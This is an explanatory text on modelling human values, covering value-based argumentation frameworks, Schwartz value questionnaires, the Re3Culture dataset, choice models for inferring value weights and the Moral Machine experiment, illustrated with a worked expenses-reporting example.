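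The framework also assumes that people agree about which value each argument promotes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon let people challenge this link by giving arguments for action a standard form: in these circumstances, we should take this action to bring about a new situation, which achieves a goal, which promotes a value. They list 17 critical questions for attacking such an argument, including whether the action would have the stated consequences and whether the goal really promotes the value. For example, if someone said that silence is loyal, an accountant could reply that it lets the friend get into worse trouble.

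### How hard the questions are to answer

Finding which arguments one audience accepts is fast, taking time roughly proportional to the number of arguments and attacks. Checking every audience is much slower because it can take one run for each strict ranking of the values, or more than 3.6 million runs for ten values.

Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that there is probably no shortcut that always works:

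| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does this particular audience accept the argument? | Linear time |
| Does at least one audience accept it? | NP-complete |
| Do all audiences accept it? | co-NP-complete |

For an *NP-complete* problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Here, a solution is an ordering under which the argument is accepted. For the co-NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, which is an ordering under which the argument is rejected.

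The proof translates a well-known hard problem into a value-based framework. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies a list of logical conditions. Each variable becomes a pair of values, and whichever ranks higher determines whether the variable is true or false. Each condition becomes an argument that attacks a target argument. Some audience accepts the target only if some assignment satisfies every condition, so a fast method for deciding whether such an audience exists would also solve the logic problem quickly.

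This matters less in small disputes. Many political and legal arguments involve only two main values, and therefore two orderings. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also report that in 2010 Dunne identified a large class of frameworks for which both hard questions can be solved efficiently. For a model with Schwartz's ten values, though, it would be sensible to check only the orderings that people in the population actually hold.

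### Arguments that serve several values

The accountant's case shows two weaknesses in the basic framework. With one argument for each option, everyone chooses as they would under a lexical ordering, so Ben stays silent and Dan reports, although their weights favour the warning. The framework also includes the warning's promotion of liberty but omits its score of 0.7 for loyalty. Bench-Capon acknowledges that values can be promoted to different degrees, but says he ignores this to keep the explanation clear.

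Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, let an argument promote several values or none. An ordering of values then no longer determines which attacks succeed. Suppose the warning promotes both loyalty and liberty, and Ben ranks loyalty higher. If his ranking means that every argument for loyalty is stronger than every argument for liberty, the warning has to be stronger than itself.

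A weaker reading avoids the contradiction by requiring only that the best argument for loyalty be stronger than every argument for liberty. Silence must then be stronger than the warning, so Ben still stays silent. Counting the warning as loyal doesn't change the outcome, because the model still cannot represent that the warning is nearly as loyal as silence and much better for liberty.

Baroni and colleagues add the missing amounts. Baroni, Fellin and colleagues, in *A Vector-Based Extension of Value-Based Argumentation for Public Interest Communication* (2024), score each argument from 0 to 1 on every value, and do the same for how much each audience cares about the value. They combine the scores into the argument's *impact* on the audience:

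$$\text{impact}_i(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}\big(c_{i,v}\,s_v(x)\big)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of values, $s_v(x)$ is how strongly argument $x$ relies on value $v$, and $c_{i,v}$ is how much audience $i$ cares about that value. An attack succeeds if the attacker's impact is at least as large as the target's.

We can apply this to the accountants using the three options' scores and each person's weights. For Ben, silence has an impact of 0.320 and the warning 0.272, so he stays silent. For Dan, reporting beats the warning by 0.217 to 0.216. Both results differ from those given by the weighted totals, because squaring favours an option that does very well on one important value.

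Like the formula, an ordinary weighted total meets the conditions that Baroni and colleagues set for an impact measure. They say that choosing between measures will take empirical evidence.

Their example, a campaign for a greener diet, also shows how sensitive the outcome can be. The campaign argues that eating less meat improves health. A critic replies that veganism may be unhealthy, and the campaign answers that many nutrition experts disagree. In the illustrative numbers, the experts' argument has an impact of 0.196 on the first audience, enough to defeat the critic's 0.190. For the second audience the figures are 0.172 and 0.176, so the experts' argument does not defeat the critic's. If these are the only three arguments, the first audience accepts the health claim and the second remains undecided.

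### Orderings that people discover while arguing

The philosopher John Searle objected that people usually work out how they rank their values by reasoning about what to do, so a model can't take the ranking as given. Bench-Capon and colleagues accept this and make the ranking an output of the discussion.

In their version, a person first sorts arguments into those they want to accept, those they want to reject and those they don't mind either way. A politician might want to accept arguments for a party's main goals and reject any argument for raising taxes. When an opponent attacks an argument the person wants to accept, the person can reply with a counterargument or declare that one value matters more than another. Each declaration becomes part of the person's ordering of values, and later declarations have to be consistent with it.

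Suppose someone feels that Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. An opponent raises the Poverty argument, which none of the other arguments attacks. The person can then keep the Compensation argument only by declaring that property matters more than life. They may accept this, or find it so unattractive that they stop insisting on payment. Either way, they have learned something about their priorities that a questionnaire might have missed.

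Dunne and Bench-Capon's *Identifying Audience Preferences in Legal and Social Domains* gives an algorithm that takes the set of arguments a person accepts and looks for an ordering of values under which an audience would accept exactly that set. Whenever one argument in the set attacks another, the attack has to fail, so the target's value must rank higher. If the two arguments promote the same value, no ordering will work. The algorithm's running time grows only with the square of the number of arguments. This problem is much easier than deciding whether any audience accepts a single argument, because the full set provides far more information about the ordering.

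The published algorithm needs an extra check. If someone chooses only Ownership and Poverty, it reports that either ordering works, although both audiences also accept Necessity. This happens because one step relies on an attack succeeding but does not record the preference that the attack needs to succeed. A programmer can catch such errors by running the four-step procedure on the ordering the algorithm returns.

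An ordering of values that emerges from one discussion may not apply to the next. Bench-Capon notes that people can change their ordering between disputes, or even during one. It is therefore safer to treat the ordering as specific to that discussion until the person has shown the same one in other cases.

People can also argue about how values are ordered. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe an extension by Sanjay Modgil in which arguments can attack attacks. "Life matters more than property" becomes an argument that blocks Ownership's attack on Necessity, and anyone who disagrees can attack it with their own reasons.

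### Explaining legal decisions

Law is one of the main uses of value-based argumentation, because judges can agree on the facts and the precedents and still disagree about the outcome. Bench-Capon applies it to three old cases about wild animals:

- In *Keeble v Hickergill* (1707), Keeble lured ducks to his pond to shoot and sell them, and a neighbour maliciously scared them away with guns. Keeble won.
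- In *Pierson v Post* (1805), Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Pierson won.
- In *Young v Hitchens* (1844), Young had almost closed his net around some fish when Hitchens went through the gap and caught them. Hitchens won.

In the fox case, the judges weighed the clarity of a rule that hunters own only what they have caught against the value of encouraging useful activities such as hunting. The majority gave priority to clarity and the dissenting judge to useful activity. The same framework represents both opinions by ordering the two values differently.

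In the fishing case, Young could argue that he was earning a living and that Hitchens had competed unfairly. He would have won under every ordering of the values if not for the argument that courts should leave the rules of competition to the legislature. The court evidently ranked this limit on its own role above protecting economic activity. Together, the decisions suggest a partial ordering, with the proper role of courts at the top, then property and economic activity, then clarity, then useful activity.

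The fit to these decisions is only weak evidence for the ordering, because Bench-Capon inferred the ordering from them. The duck case also has two possible explanations, since the court may have ranked either Keeble's property rights or his livelihood above clarity. Predicting later decisions would be a better test, but the ordering might have changed by then. Bench-Capon traces judges' priorities to legal culture, social attitudes and political ideology, all of which differ between countries and can change over time.

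Atkinson and Bench-Capon compared the predictions of value profiles with behaviour in 15 small-scale societies, where researchers had asked people to play the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the money. The profiles represented three ways of life: cooperative, based on commercial exchange, and solitary. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that the profiles predicted offers and rejections very close to the real ones. But they built the profiles years after the results came out, so a stronger test would use societies whose results the modellers hadn't seen.

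## Asking people for their priorities

To learn how its 400 employees rank their values, a firm can send them all a questionnaire, since it can't draw out everyone's ranking through argument. Standard questionnaires take a few minutes and ask about life in general, so the firm can reuse the answers for many decisions. However, a person who ranks loyalty first in general may rank it lower when a friend has inflated an expense claim.

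### The Schwartz questionnaires

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares four questionnaires that Schwartz developed to measure the basic values in his theory. The *Schwartz Value Survey* lists 57 abstract values, each with a short explanation. Respondents first choose their most and least important values, then rate the rest relative to those two on a scale from −1 to 7. This assumes that people have thought about their values in the abstract and can report them. People with little education find the survey difficult.

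The other three are versions of the *Portrait Values Questionnaire*, which describes people and asks how much each one resembles the respondent. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits and six possible answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Three of the portraits come close to the accountant's values. One person wants to be loyal to friends, another thinks everyone in the world deserves equal treatment, and a third likes to be free and not depend on others.

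To get a score for each value, researchers reverse the answers so that 6 means most important, then average the answers to that value's portraits. Universalism has three portraits and the other nine values have two each. The benevolence score averages the answers to the loyalty portrait and one about helping the people around you, so a person who sticks by friends but rarely helps anyone else gets a middling score.

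| Questionnaire | Items | Minutes | Values | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 10–20 | 10 | 0.61 |
| Portraits, 40 items | 40 | 4–8 | 10 | 0.64 |
| Portraits, 21 items | 21 | 2–5 | 10 | 0.57 |
| Portraits, revised | 57 | 4–8 | 10 or 19 | 0.77 or 0.72 |

The 21-item version falls well short of the usual minimum reliability of 0.70. Answers to two nearly identical portraits would agree better, but the portraits would cover less of the value. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz examine this trade-off in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* and report that early tests had trouble telling the ten values apart. GESIS, a German social science institute, estimates a correlation of 0.98 between power and achievement in the German data, so the short version can hardly show which of the two a German respondent puts first.

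The revised version does better. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested it on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. It takes only a few minutes longer than the 21-item version, so a firm that wants individual profiles should probably use it.

The revised version also has simpler wording. The older portraits use two sentences, and a person may agree with one but not the other. One portrait describes a person who thinks people should do what they're told and should follow rules even when nobody is watching. Ada might follow the expenses rules strictly but ignore a manager's orders, so no single answer would fit her. In *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) likewise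 cut the European Social Survey's portraits to one statement each and replaced the separate male and female versions with descriptions of "this person".

All these questionnaires avoid naming a situation. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) explains why, using a popular survey that infers people's values from the goals they choose for their country. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people who counted as materialists rose or fell substantially, depending on whether inflation or unemployment was high. People with opposite values can also make the same choice. Someone who picks free speech may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

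### Centred scores

People use rating scales differently. Suppose Ed and Fay rate the accountant's three values from 1 to 6.

| | Fairness | Loyalty | Liberty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed's ratings | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fay's ratings | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ed's centred scores | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Fay's centred scores | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Ed rates his least important value higher than Fay rates her most important one. A model that predicted silence from a high loyalty rating would expect Ed to protect the friend and Fay to report him, although they have the same ordering. A *centred score* removes the difference by subtracting a person's average rating of all values from the rating of each one:

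$$c_{i,v} = r_{i,v} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{i,k}.$$

Here $r_{i,v}$ is person $i$'s rating of value $v$, and $K$ is the number of values. GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing the priorities of people or groups and for correlating a value with another variable, such as voting. It recommends the original ratings for regressions that include several values at once, because those regressions already correct for differences in how people use the rating scale.

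Researchers also centre scores in slightly different ways. GESIS subtracts the average of all 21 answers, which gives universalism extra weight because it has three portraits. If someone rates universalism 6 and everything else 4, universalism's centred score is 1.71 using the average of all the answers and 1.80 using the average of the ten value scores. The order of the values is the same either way, but a comparison between studies should use one method.

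Centring discards the overall level of the ratings. Ed may care deeply about all three values and Fay little about any of them, and that difference might affect whether either of them does anything about the expenses. But we can't tell from the ratings whether Ed is more committed than Fay or just tends to give higher numbers.

Centring also makes the scores depend on one another, because each person's scores must add up to zero. If people's ratings of three values are unrelated, the centred scores will still correlate at about −0.5, and with ten values at about −0.11. A modeller who finds a weak negative correlation between two centred values should therefore check that it is stronger than centring alone would produce.

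Centring doesn't remove differences in spread. If Gus rates the values 6, 4 and 2, his centred scores are +2, 0 and −2, twice as far apart as Ed's. Gus may have stronger priorities, or he may just tend to choose extreme answers.

Centred scores also aren't value weights, since some are negative. A modeller has to convert them, and the choice of method can change the recommendation. Dividing each of Ed's original ratings by their total gives weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. With these, warning the friend privately beats reporting by 0.65 to 0.50. Another common method raises $e$ to the power of each centred score, then divides each result by their total. This gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and reporting wins by 0.66 to 0.58. We can't determine from Ed's answers which conversion is right. To find his weights, the firm would have to ask how much of one value he would give up for another.

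### Rating, ranking and best–worst choices

The firm could avoid the problem of high and low raters by making people choose between values. In a *forced ranking*, as in Rokeach's survey, the respondent puts the whole list in order. In a *best–worst* task, the respondent sees a few values at a time and picks the most and the least important.

When a person picks the best and worst of four values, that choice settles five of the six comparisons between them, all but the order of the middle two. With ten values, 15 sets of four are enough for every pair to appear together twice. The modeller can then score each value by the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst. Because pairs repeat, the modeller can also check how consistent a person's choices are, which isn't possible with a single ranking.

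| Method | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Importance of each value, with ties | Depends on how people use the scale |
| Forced ranking | A full strict order | Invents differences; tiring for long lists |
| Best–worst choices | An order, with a check on consistency | Needs many screens; hides overall importance |

Ed and Fay would give identical answers to a ranking or a best–worst task, but so would Ada and Dan. Ratings might at least show that Dan's priorities are closer together than Ada's. The Schwartz Value Survey combines the methods by having people choose the values at their extremes before they rate, but Schwartz considers it problematic online because people must read through the lists first.

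### What Re3Culture asked

Schwartz accepts that people's priorities in a particular situation may vary around their general ones. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Re3Culture dataset, which can be used to measure how much they vary. The dataset links questionnaires to ranked values in concrete situations for more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The paper's most detailed count is 924 participants, with 342 in Singapore, 210 in China, and 186 each in Japan and South Korea.

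Participants first completed the 21 portraits and a questionnaire on cultural dimensions by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. They then worked through a series of situations, typically about a dozen each:

1. The participant picks a topic, such as family or work, and writes three to five ranked principles about how people in the culture should behave.
2. The participant picks a question on that topic and keeps it only if it scores at least 4 out of 5 for importance to the culture, distinctiveness and realism.
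3. The participant selects the values that matter for the answer from a list of about a dozen, adds any that are missing, and ranks them.
4. The participant writes an answer guided by that ranking and lists responses to avoid.

They did the last two steps twice, once for what their community would expect and once for themselves. The result is 6,402 annotated situations.

The sample is broad but not representative. Local companies recruited people with consistent ties to one culture and some familiarity with language models. They aimed to cover different ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups. People with mixed backgrounds were less likely to qualify, which could make each culture look more uniform than it is. All four countries are in Asia, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

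Language models also screened the candidate questions and kept those for which role-played members of different cultures gave different answers. The lists of values came from the same answers, although participants could add values of their own.

### General and concrete priorities

The central test was whether a participant's questionnaire predicted how that person ranked values in a situation. GPT-5.4 matched each value the participant had selected to one of Schwartz's ten values. Yao and colleagues then checked whether the top-ranked value scored higher on the questionnaire than the others the participant had selected. It did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Questionnaires from people with very different profiles predicted the rankings less well, so the participant's own answers carry a little information.

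Priorities also changed with the topic. Across the four cultures, conformity received a larger share of the emphasis than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but a much smaller share on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

These results show that a questionnaire is a poor substitute for asking about the situation, but not that people's weights change between situations. Their answers may also change because the options in a given situation differ more on some values than on others. Ben gives liberty a weight of 0.25 and fairness 0.15. In the expenses case, the options' liberty scores range from 0.4 to 0.8, so liberty can add at most 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 to the difference between two options' totals. Fairness scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, so fairness can add up to 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. If we asked Ben which values mattered in this decision, he could honestly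 put fairness above liberty without changing his weights.

Schwartz allows for this by saying that a value's contribution to an action depends on both its relevance and its importance. Questions about how to live make self-direction relevant to everyone. To separate the two explanations, Re3Culture would have needed participants to score how well each possible answer served each value.

The 53% may also understate how well the questionnaire predicts. Participants selected about three values per situation, and the test ignores the values they left out. If the questionnaire correctly predicted that Ben would select loyalty and leave out power, that would not raise its score. GPT-5.4's assignments also add errors. For example, the most common value in the codebook, "maintaining social harmony and stability", could reasonably count as security or conformity.

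Measurement noise in the questionnaire explains only a little of the weak result. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the chance of ordering a pair correctly depends on their correlation $r$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

An accuracy of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. Correcting for the short questionnaire's typical consistency of 0.57 raises the correlation to about 0.12 and the accuracy to 54%. The real correction is probably somewhat larger, since the difference between two noisy scores is less reliable than either score.

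Noise in the situations matters more, because each one is a single observation with its own peculiarities. If a person's situations have only their general priorities in common, a questionnaire that correlates at 0.09 with the ranking in one situation should correlate at about 0.3 with the average ranking across twelve, which would raise the accuracy to roughly 60%. Re3Culture has enough situations per person to make this comparison, which would be a fairer test of a questionnaire meant to measure general priorities.

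A much smaller study suggests that relationships matter as well as topics. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, had a language model rate the values that 18 people expressed in 79 chat logs with friends, relatives and colleagues. A classifier using only these values matched new conversations to the right chat partner with twice the odds of a random guess. For someone with four chat partners, that would mean being right 40% of the time instead of 25%. The differences between relationships also matched those the participants had reported before seeing the results.

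This shows that people express different values to different audiences, but people also discuss different subjects with their bosses than with their mothers. We therefore can't tell from the study whether Ben's weights change when he talks to his boss, or whether his boss just raises subjects on which loyalty seldom matters.

### Stated values and behaviour

The European Social Survey includes the portraits partly because values help to predict attitudes and behaviour. The evidence for this is better than the Re3Culture result might suggest. By the same formula, the results from the study of Cardiff students mean that the refined Schwartz values would identify the more helpful of two students about 62% of the time and the more environmentally friendly one about 66% of the time. Valuing fairness over loyalty would identify the person more willing to report 59% of the time.

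Schwartz adds that religiosity usually correlates most positively with tradition and most negatively with hedonism, and that its correlations with the values in between follow their order around the circle. This pattern would be hard to explain if the answers were mostly noise.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible because the studies tested different things. The Cardiff study compared people on how they generally behave, which averages over many occasions, while Re3Culture compared values within one person on one occasion. The Cardiff analysis also fitted the importance of each of the 19 values to the behaviour it was predicting, while Re3Culture used the questionnaire's ordering unchanged.

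The behavioural evidence relies on what people say they do or would do, which is a weaker test than observing what they do. The students described their own behaviour, so those who like to feel environmentally responsible may have exaggerated both how much they value the environment and how much they do to protect it. The whistleblowing survey asked what people would do, and saying that one would report a friend is easier than doing it.

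A firm could therefore reasonably use a questionnaire to compare departments or make a first guess about a new employee. It shouldn't rely on the questionnaire to decide what Ben would want in the expenses case when someone could ask him about that case. The firm could also change the instructions to ask about values at work, as Schwartz suggests for researchers interested in one setting.

### Cultures, subgroups and simulated participants

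Yao and colleagues also compared groups by their average centred scores on the ten values. On a six-point scale, the average gap was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. They conclude that a sample drawn from one age group or region can't represent the whole culture, which fits the earlier evidence of large differences within countries.

Chance produces larger gaps between small groups, however, and the subgroups are much smaller than the national samples. If two groups of 30 people had identical priorities on average, and individual centred scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, the measured gap between the groups would still average about 0.16, compared with about 0.07 for two groups of 186. Some of the 0.306 is therefore probably sampling error, and the true differences between subgroups may be further below those between cultures than the measured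 differences are.

In another comparison, Yao and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for the participants. They gave models a culture to represent, or the demographic profile of one person, and had them answer the same questionnaires. The simulated participants varied less than the human groups. They also resembled adults under 45 more than older ones, and in Singapore they resembled the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities more than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

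The set-up partly explains the lack of variety. The models answered once per profile at a low temperature, a setting that reduces randomness, while sampling error made the human groups look more varied than they are. The uneven resemblance is harder to attribute to the set-up, and it means that a firm that simulated its staff would probably misrepresent its older employees most.

### Personal and perceived-community values

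People can rank values differently when asked what matters to them than when asked what their community expects. One participant in Singapore considered whether a person should stay out of the spotlight. This participant ranked public modesty first and rewarding competence second for the community, but put rewarding competence first in the personal ranking and left modesty out.

Across the sample, people's personal answers and their answers about their community were similar but not the same. Yao and colleagues warn that perceived-community answers may overstate highly visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people want. In nearly every culture, the simulated participants' answers were closer to the perceived-community answers than to the personal ones, so the simulations may mostly reproduce a culture's public image.

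The study's procedure may have affected the size of the gap between personal and community answers. Participants always answered for the community first, which could have influenced their personal answers. Reviewers also returned work from anyone whose two answers were very similar in more than 80% of cases. People who agreed with their community therefore had a reason to invent disagreements.

A firm surveying its accountants needs to decide whether to ask what they personally prefer or what they think others expect. Suppose most of them would prefer to warn a friend, but each believes that colleagues expect a formal report. A survey about expectations would support a strict reporting policy that few of them want. To advise Ben on his decision, the firm should use his answers about his personal preferences. His beliefs about what others expect still help predict what he will do, because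 he may follow a norm he doesn't share.

### Choices with reasons

It is often hard to infer a person's values from their choice alone. Yao and colleagues looked at 775 conversations from PRISM, an earlier dataset in which people chose between answers from language models and explained their choices. All the conversations were about values or controversial topics, yet people cited agreement with their values in only 11.4% of explanations, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factual accuracy. They did not consistently cite values more often when the two answers differed more in the values they expressed.

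GPT-5.4 classified these explanations and counted only the reasons people stated. Some users may have called an answer helpful because it agreed with them. The 11.4% is therefore probably a low estimate of how often values affected the choice, but it is still a good reason not to treat every preference as evidence about values.

Different values can also lead to the same choice. Two participants in Singapore considered whether neighbours should pressure people to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Both said it should be a personal choice. One ranked educating people with facts first and using resources wisely second, while the other ranked freedom of choice first. Yao and colleagues picked such cases to illustrate the point, so these examples don't show how common this is.

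*Participatory value elicitation* deals with this by asking people to make a choice in a realistic case and give their reasons, and then involving them in interpreting the answers. The firm could do it in four steps:

1. Present the expenses case and ask each person to choose an option.
2. Ask which values decided it, in what order, and why.
3. Compare the stated order with the choice.
4. Show the person any conflict and ask which part to correct.

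If Ben says he warned his friend out of loyalty, the firm can ask why he didn't stay silent, which he scored as more loyal. He might answer that the warning is nearly as loyal and much fairer, which would give the firm information about his weights. The firm can also learn of a motive unrelated to loyalty, or a value missing from the list.

Re3Culture covers most of these steps, and its results suggest that stated priorities are useful but only weakly reflected in what people write. A language model judged that 95.3% of the written answers matched the participants' ranked values. When Yao and colleagues swapped the top two values and left the answers unchanged, the match fell to 84.5%. The answers therefore reflect the order to some extent, but most were compatible with either order. The model found clear evidence of the stated order in only 34.9% of cases, and of the swapped order in 12.5%.

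The 95.3% is also partly a result of quality control. Reviewers sent back answers that relied mostly on a low-ranked value, so participants had to make their answers and rankings agree. This is reasonable for producing a clean dataset, but it hides how often people's first answers conflict with their stated priorities. A firm should keep the first answer as well as the corrected one.

Reasons can mislead too, because people may give the most respectable reason instead of the real one, and those who write well can seem to have clearer priorities than those who don't. The method is also slow. Re3Culture's reviewers sent work back if an annotator spent less than eight minutes each on more than half of the situations. The 21 portraits take at most five minutes in total. A sensible compromise would be to give everyone the questionnaire and ask for choices and reasons only in the few cases that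 matter most to the firm.

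## Learning priorities from people's choices

A firm that knows how Ada acted in a few dozen past cases could estimate her weights without asking her about values. It would look for the weights that make her recorded choices most likely under the weighted model. This works only if values drove the choices, and people often choose for other reasons. When Yao and colleagues examined why people preferred one language model's answer to another's, few of the explanations mentioned values. The method is therefore most reliable for choices like the accountant's, where the options differ mainly on the values in the model.

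### The logistic choice model

The weighted totals imply that Ada always reports her friend. With a margin of only 0.03, it is more plausible that she would report in some cases like this one and give a private warning in others. A choice model allows for this by turning totals into probabilities. It gives each option a strength, $e^{\beta U_j(o)}$, and assumes that the chance of choosing an option is its share of the total strength. (The Plackett–Luce model builds rankings with the same rule.) For two options $a$ and $b$, this gives

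$$P_j(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{\beta U_j(a)}}{e^{\beta U_j(a)} + e^{\beta U_j(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U_j(a) - U_j(b))}}.$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, and the right-hand side is the logistic function. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently a person follows their weights. The person chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero, and nearly always chooses the option with the higher total when $\beta$ is very large.

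Suppose $\beta$ is 10, so we multiply each total by 10. Ada's totals become 6.25 for reporting and 5.95 for the warning. The difference is 0.3, so she reports with probability 1 / (1 + $e^{-0.3}$), or about 0.57. Dan's totals become 4.95 and 6.45, so he reports with probability 0.18.

To estimate the weights, we can rewrite the model in terms of the options' scores:

$$\log \frac{P_j(a \succ b)}{P_j(b \succ a)} = \sum_v \beta w_{j,v}\,\big[g_v(a) - g_v(b)\big].$$

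This is an ordinary logistic regression with the differences in scores as its inputs. It estimates the products $\beta w_{j,v}$, which for Ada are 6.0, 2.5 and 1.5. Because her weights add up to 1, the products add up to $\beta$, which is 10, and dividing each product by $\beta$ recovers her weights.

Close decisions take a lot of data to measure. If Ada reports 57% of the time, the firm would need roughly 170 independent answers before her preference stood out clearly from chance. Asking her the same question 170 times wouldn't work, because she would remember her earlier answers.

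### Choosing questions that separate people

Ben and Cleo both prefer the private warning when all three options are available. A firm that recorded only this choice couldn't tell them apart, although Ben puts loyalty first and Cleo puts liberty first. If the firm removes the warning and asks them to choose between reporting and silence, Ben stays silent (0.68 to 0.295) and Cleo reports (0.48 to 0.46).

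The table shows the probability that each person picks the first option in each pair, with $\beta$ at 10.

| Choice | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report rather than warn | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Warn rather than stay silent | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Report rather than stay silent | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Cleo only slightly prefers reporting to silence, so "stay silent" is weaker evidence than "report". "Report" is about 26 times as likely to come from Cleo as from Ben, while "stay silent" is only about twice as likely to come from Ben as from Cleo. If the answer is "stay silent", the firm should ask a second question before deciding which of them it is dealing with.

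The most useful questions are those that people with different plausible weights would answer differently. Suppose the firm knows nothing about a new employee and considers every combination of weights equally likely. The warning ranks above reporting under about 80% of the combinations and above silence under about 87%, so the firm could guess those answers in advance. Reporting ranks above silence under 44%, which is the closest to an even split, so the firm should ask about that pair first.

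Some ambiguities remain no matter how often the firm asks about the same case. Someone with weights of about 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06, and a $\beta$ of 11.9, would answer all three questions with exactly the same probabilities as Ada. This happens because three options give only two independent differences between totals, but the regression has three numbers to estimate. The firm needs a second case with a different pattern of scores, such as one where two options are equally fair but differ in loyalty and liberty.

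### Learning from sequences of actions

Some decisions involve several steps over time. The accountant might warn the friend in March, check the next claim, and report it in June. Computer scientists represent such decisions as a *Markov decision process*, in which a person moves from one situation to another by choosing actions, and each action brings a reward that depends on the situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the rewards from the person's behaviour. To represent values, a modeller gives each action a separate reward for each value and combines these rewards according to how much weight the person gives each value.

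The identification problem is worse in inverse reinforcement learning, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists several criteria researchers have used to choose among the candidates, including entropy and how closely the resulting behaviour matches the person's. These criteria narrow the candidates to one reward function, but it may not be the person's actual one.

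Behaviour also reveals little about the options a person would never choose. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that rewards learned from good behaviour may fail to rank two mediocre plans. In their 2026 paper, people instead compare pairs of whole sequences of actions. The method sums the rewards along each sequence and applies the Bradley–Terry model to the two sums.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

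A session has 13 scenarios. In each one, the car can stay on course or swerve, and somebody dies either way. The website fills the scenarios with random combinations of 20 characters, who differ in age, gender, fitness, social status and species. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally.

Because the combinations are random, researchers can estimate a preference by comparing how often people spare characters with and without some attribute, such as being young, averaged over everything else. The project's website publishes these estimates for 117 countries, scaled from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores for four of these countries.

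| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that Japanese participants had the weakest preference for saving more people among the 117 countries, not that they were indifferent to the number of deaths. Each row also has its own scale, so the table can't show whether Americans care more about saving more people than about saving younger people. To find a country's priorities, a modeller would need the unscaled estimates.

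Awad and colleagues grouped the countries into three clusters. The security company Sophos, in *self driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice* (2018), and Quartz, in *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, describe their members:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, along with Kenya and South Africa.
- The Eastern cluster contains China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
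- The Southern cluster contains Latin American countries and some places with French influence, including France.

*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) explains that the clusters group countries with similar estimates across all the attributes, so the geographical names are only approximate. China and Japan, for example, are both in the Eastern cluster, but China has a weaker preference than Japan for sparing the young and a stronger one for sparing more people, so a cluster average would misstate both countries' preferences.

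The sample is a serious weakness. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, describes the participants as volunteers who took part through the website. People who seek out a website about fatal crashes may differ from their compatriots, and may differ more in some countries than in others, so part of a measured difference between countries could come from who took part. Collecting more answers in the same way wouldn't fix this.

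A large dataset can also contain strange results. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) describes a dilemma with four people on one side and a dog and three cats on the other. According to the data, over 99% of the 649 participants who saw it chose to kill the people. Agrawal and colleagues suspect noise because both of their models predicted the opposite. Ordinary mistakes by participants would hardly produce such a lopsided result, so a fault in the data seems more likely.

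Other critics object to the dilemmas. *What should AI see?* (2022) reports that much of the criticism concerns pairings such as athletes against overweight people. If participants ignore fitness, they will spare the two groups at about equal rates, so the design can reveal indifference. But participants who think nobody should make such a choice have no way to say so.

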